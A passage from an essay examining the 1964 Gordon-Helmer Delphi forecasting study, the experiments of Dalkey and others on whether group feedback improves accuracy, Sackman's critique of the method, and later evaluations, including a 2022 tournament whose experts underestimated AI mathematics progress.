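On questions the panels answered more than once, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. It shrank most in the Science panel, to 60% of its original width, and least in the Automation panel, to 73%. These figures exclude some less important questions that Gordon and Helmer had dropped, on which opinions were far apart. They could not say whether the panels would have converged on those too. They also did not have a committee discuss the same questions in person, so the study left open whether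 a meeting would have produced more agreement.

The quartile range was also about as long as the number of years to the median date, and the median fell on average about a third of the way along it. If the median date was x years ahead, the lower quartile was therefore about 2x/3 years ahead and the upper quartile about 5x/3. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years away, the range would typically run from 1988 to 2024.

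The typical 90% date, at about 1.8x, was only slightly later than this upper quartile. A quarter of the panel gave an event less than an even chance of happening by the upper-quartile date, yet a typical respondent was 90% sure it would happen by a date only a few years after that. Respondents had seen how widely their colleagues disagreed, but many seem to have made little allowance for the others being right.

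Gordon and Helmer attributed some of the Weapons panel's disagreement to uncertainty over whether crash programmes would happen. For more than half of the weapons, members thought such a programme would at least halve the wait. When they had to give a single date, instead of one that assumed business as usual, the quartile range typically became about 40% wider. The Space panel's single dates hid a similar uncertainty about funding.

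### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

People can agree because they know the answer, or because they have all seen the same wrong number. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) describes a 1938 study of this by the psychologist Douglas McGregor, who asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Without any figures, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. People who knew the true current membership, about 35,000, mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000. When McGregor gave the first group figures that were five times too high, the middle half of its answers narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000.

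Delphi panellists see their own group's median rather than a false figure supplied by the experimenter, but if that median is wrong, moving towards it likewise produces agreement on a wrong answer. According to Sackman, Helmer ran a Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election in which seven panellists converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner, but Dwight Eisenhower won.

Every panel in the 1964 study had the turnover that complicates the hereditary-defects and IQ forecasts. Between 36% and 53% of each panel's members took part in only one round. The published percentages and reply counts imply that the Science panel had 36 members, only three of whom answered all four questionnaires. The Weapons panel was the most stable, with 10 of its 25 members answering all four.

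### The weaknesses that Gordon and Helmer admitted

Gordon and Helmer thought turnover had made it harder for the panels to agree, and suggested contracts to keep members from dropping out. They also blamed the two-month gaps between rounds, during which some people lost interest and others may have changed their opinions because of the news.

Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual change. One respondent pointed out that two people could agree on everything about technology and politics and still give dates at opposite ends of the range if they read the question differently. If so, clearer wording could narrow the range without anyone learning anything about the future, as may have happened with the reworded IQ question.

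Expertise within each panel was uneven because the panel covered a wide field, and volunteers from other panels diluted it further. One respondent would have preferred a single expert to several experts mixed with incompetent guessers. Gordon and Helmer suggested that future respondents rate their own competence on each question.

Using the median also put unusual opinions at a disadvantage. Someone who disagreed with the majority could in principle win the others over by giving reasons, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed the minority hard enough for reasons or given the panel enough opportunity to criticise those reasons. They thought they should have done both, even if it took another round.

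Gordon and Helmer were less worried by the objection that publishing a forecast might change whether it came true. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of war would frighten governments into reducing the chance to 30%, while announcing 10% would make them complacent and raise it to 50%. If the effect changes smoothly with the number announced, some figure between 10% and 80% must still be right once announced, though the argument does not show how a panel would find it. Gordon and Helmer accepted that a respondent might still adjust an answer to influence events.

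### Did feedback make the answers more accurate?

Gordon and Helmer called for research into whether people changed their answers because of good arguments or social pressure. Norman Dalkey, who had worked with Helmer on the first Delphi studies, later tested the method with questions whose answers he could check. His experiments, reported in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969), used students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again.

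The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51, so it improved in 64% of the cases where it changed, which is unlikely to be chance. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate to begin with. The others moved towards the middle of the group, which shifted the group's answer towards that of the better-informed people who hadn't changed theirs. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more, but this effect was much weaker than the pull of the median.

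In a separate test, people with unusual answers gave their reasons, and Dalkey passed these on to the group. This did not make the answers more accurate. Sharing reasons might still help experts with a difficult technical problem, but this test gives no evidence that it would correct a mistaken majority.

Estimating an existing fact is different from forecasting, so Dalkey and Brown (1971) tested real forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. In May 1969 they divided 151 students into eight groups and gave each group 20 questions about events up to about six months ahead. The groups answered 40 different questions in total, of which 32 could later be scored. Students predicted, for example, how many votes Georges Pompidou would receive in the French presidential election and how long the first American astronaut to leave the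 lunar module would spend on the Moon's surface.

After feedback, the group medians improved in 45 cases, stayed the same in 69 and got worse in 14. The improvements were small. Dalkey and Brown measured error as the ratio between the group's answer and the true one. In the groups that gave a single figure for each question, the average error fell from a factor of about 2.7 to about 2.6.

In both experiments, the answers converged much more than they improved. On 29 of the 32 forecasting questions, the error grew relative to the spread of the answers. Before feedback, wide disagreement was a useful sign that the group was probably far from the truth. Afterwards, the narrower spread made the groups look more reliable than they were. If the 1964 panels behaved the same way, their initial quartile ranges may have reflected their ignorance better than the final ones did, at least for questions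 whose wording did not change.

### Sackman's critique

The sharpest criticism came from Harold Sackman at RAND, who examined about 150 Delphi studies for the US Air Force and judged the method by professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires. He advised governments and companies to stop using it until researchers had established that it worked. His case rested mainly on how the studies were done. He had not compared a large set of forecasts with events, and he acknowledged that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable.

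Sackman first questioned whether the experts were needed. In a study published in 1950, better-informed people got 56% of short-term predictions right and less-informed people 50%, a difference that could easily be chance among 26 participants. In a later Canadian study of home communications, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave similar forecasts. Sackman also asked his own students to put the 1964 study's automation and science forecasts in order of date. The correlation between their order and the panels' was typically about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The exercise was informal, and the students had about six more years of history to draw on. It suggests that experts may add little, but it isn't evidence that either group was wrong, because it compared the students' answers with the panels' and not with what happened.

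Choosing experts can also introduce bias, and taking the median doesn't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. Sackman cited a Delphi study of safe exposure to asbestos, carried out for the US government. According to a magazine report he quoted, all but one member of its health panel had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or had done research that the industry supported. The remaining member asked why anyone was guessing at the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

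Sackman thought Delphi's advantage over meetings was unproven. In Dalkey's first comparison, the questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 1966 doctoral study of economic forecasts favoured Delphi more strongly, but Sackman objected that its discussion groups had no leaders and had to follow an artificial timetable. A 1970 study of software estimates found that people did substantially better face to face.

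He also called the consensus "specious", comparing it to a 1930s experiment in which people watched a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light appeared to move, and after hearing each other's estimates, people soon agreed on how far it had moved. The experiment is good evidence that people will converge when there is nothing to know. But Dalkey's students moved towards the right answer more often than away from it, so conformity can't explain everything that happens in a Delphi study.

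His complaint about vague questions applies to the 1964 study. He imagined asking a panel when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace, and noted that the term could refer to printed books, the telephone, radio or the home computer. Some of the 1964 automation forecasts are just as hard to judge, although the forecast of a crewed Moon landing is not. He suspected that respondents answered such questions without much thought. When he filled in a 207-item questionnaire himself, in about the hour its director had suggested, he spent an average of 19 seconds on each item.

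The published results could look more precise than they were, because charts of the middle half of the answers hid the extremes and researchers rarely reported how much a small panel's median might vary by chance. Sackman also objected to plans to check old forecasts by asking people whether the forecasts had come true, because this would use one set of opinions to validate another. The same objection applies to any score based on raters' judgments, including Albright's score for *The Year 2000*.

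Dalkey and Sackman perhaps disagreed most clearly about anonymity. Dalkey thought sharing responsibility freed people to say what they believed. Sackman thought it meant nobody had to answer for the result, because the director could say he was only reporting the experts' opinions, each expert was hidden in the group, and the client could say he had relied on the best available advice. Sackman wanted opposing groups to challenge each other openly, and thought pressing for consensus discouraged this. He also accused Delphi researchers of ignoring decades of work on questionnaires and group behaviour, and of rarely criticising one another's studies.

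### What the defenders replied

Some defenders told Sackman that Delphi was a tool and did not need a new experiment for each use. He answered that this was true of a ruler but not of a questionnaire, whose results depend on who answers it and under what conditions. The panel turnover and reworded questions in the 1964 study support his point.

Others valued the method mainly as a way to get people thinking together. In *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) defined it broadly as a way of structuring communication so that a group could deal with a complex problem, and called it "more of an art than a science". This is a reasonable defence of using Delphi to collect ideas or find out where experts disagree, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether to believe a forecast date.

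Helmer made the strongest case for the forecasts themselves, though he did not mention Sackman. He repeated the 1964 argument that a forecast only has to be better than the guesses planners would otherwise make, and added that it should separate uncertainty that better information could remove from uncertainty that nobody can avoid. A company that knows an event has a 60% chance of happening can prepare for both outcomes, but if it relies on a confident prediction, it might have no alternative plan.

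That is a fair answer to anyone who expects every forecast to come true, but a planner can prepare sensibly only if the stated chances are roughly right. Helmer wrote that the usefulness of forecasts depends on their precision and reliability. Even a planner who relied on the 1964 panels' 90% dates would have been unprepared for the long delays to fusion power and general immunisation.

Helmer also recommended cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. It was meant to address a weakness of the 1964 study, which mostly estimated the date of each event separately. If the Space panel had estimated how a funding cut would affect each of its forecasts, readers could have seen that many of them depended on the same funding decision, although the estimates would still have been expert guesses.

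### How far do the tests apply to long-range forecasts?

Later experiments mostly favoured Delphi. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed the published comparisons. Delphi groups did better than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Many of these studies used students and questions whose answers researchers could check quickly. They are good evidence that Delphi can improve on a first guess or an unstructured meeting, but provide little evidence of how accurate it is decades ahead.

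A more recent test used real experts and covered about three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting, made predictions, discussed them in teams and revised them. In 2025 the institute checked the early results and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong here, which counts against the view that expertise makes no difference, though one surprise does not show that either group was badly calibrated.

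Sackman also described a study in which two groups of experts estimated when the same 55 events would happen. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. Two panels with the same training and assumptions can agree and both be wrong, so this result doesn't test accuracy either, though some took it as a sign of reliability.

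These results can't replace comparing long-range forecasts with what happened. In Dalkey's experiments, the answer already existed and some members of the group knew more about it than others, so feedback could bring the group closer to what its best-informed members knew. Nobody on the 1964 panels knew how much Congress would spend on space in the 1970s or which obstacles fusion researchers would meet in the 1980s. Better questions and more rounds could have drawn out more of what the panelists knew, but not knowledge that none of them had.
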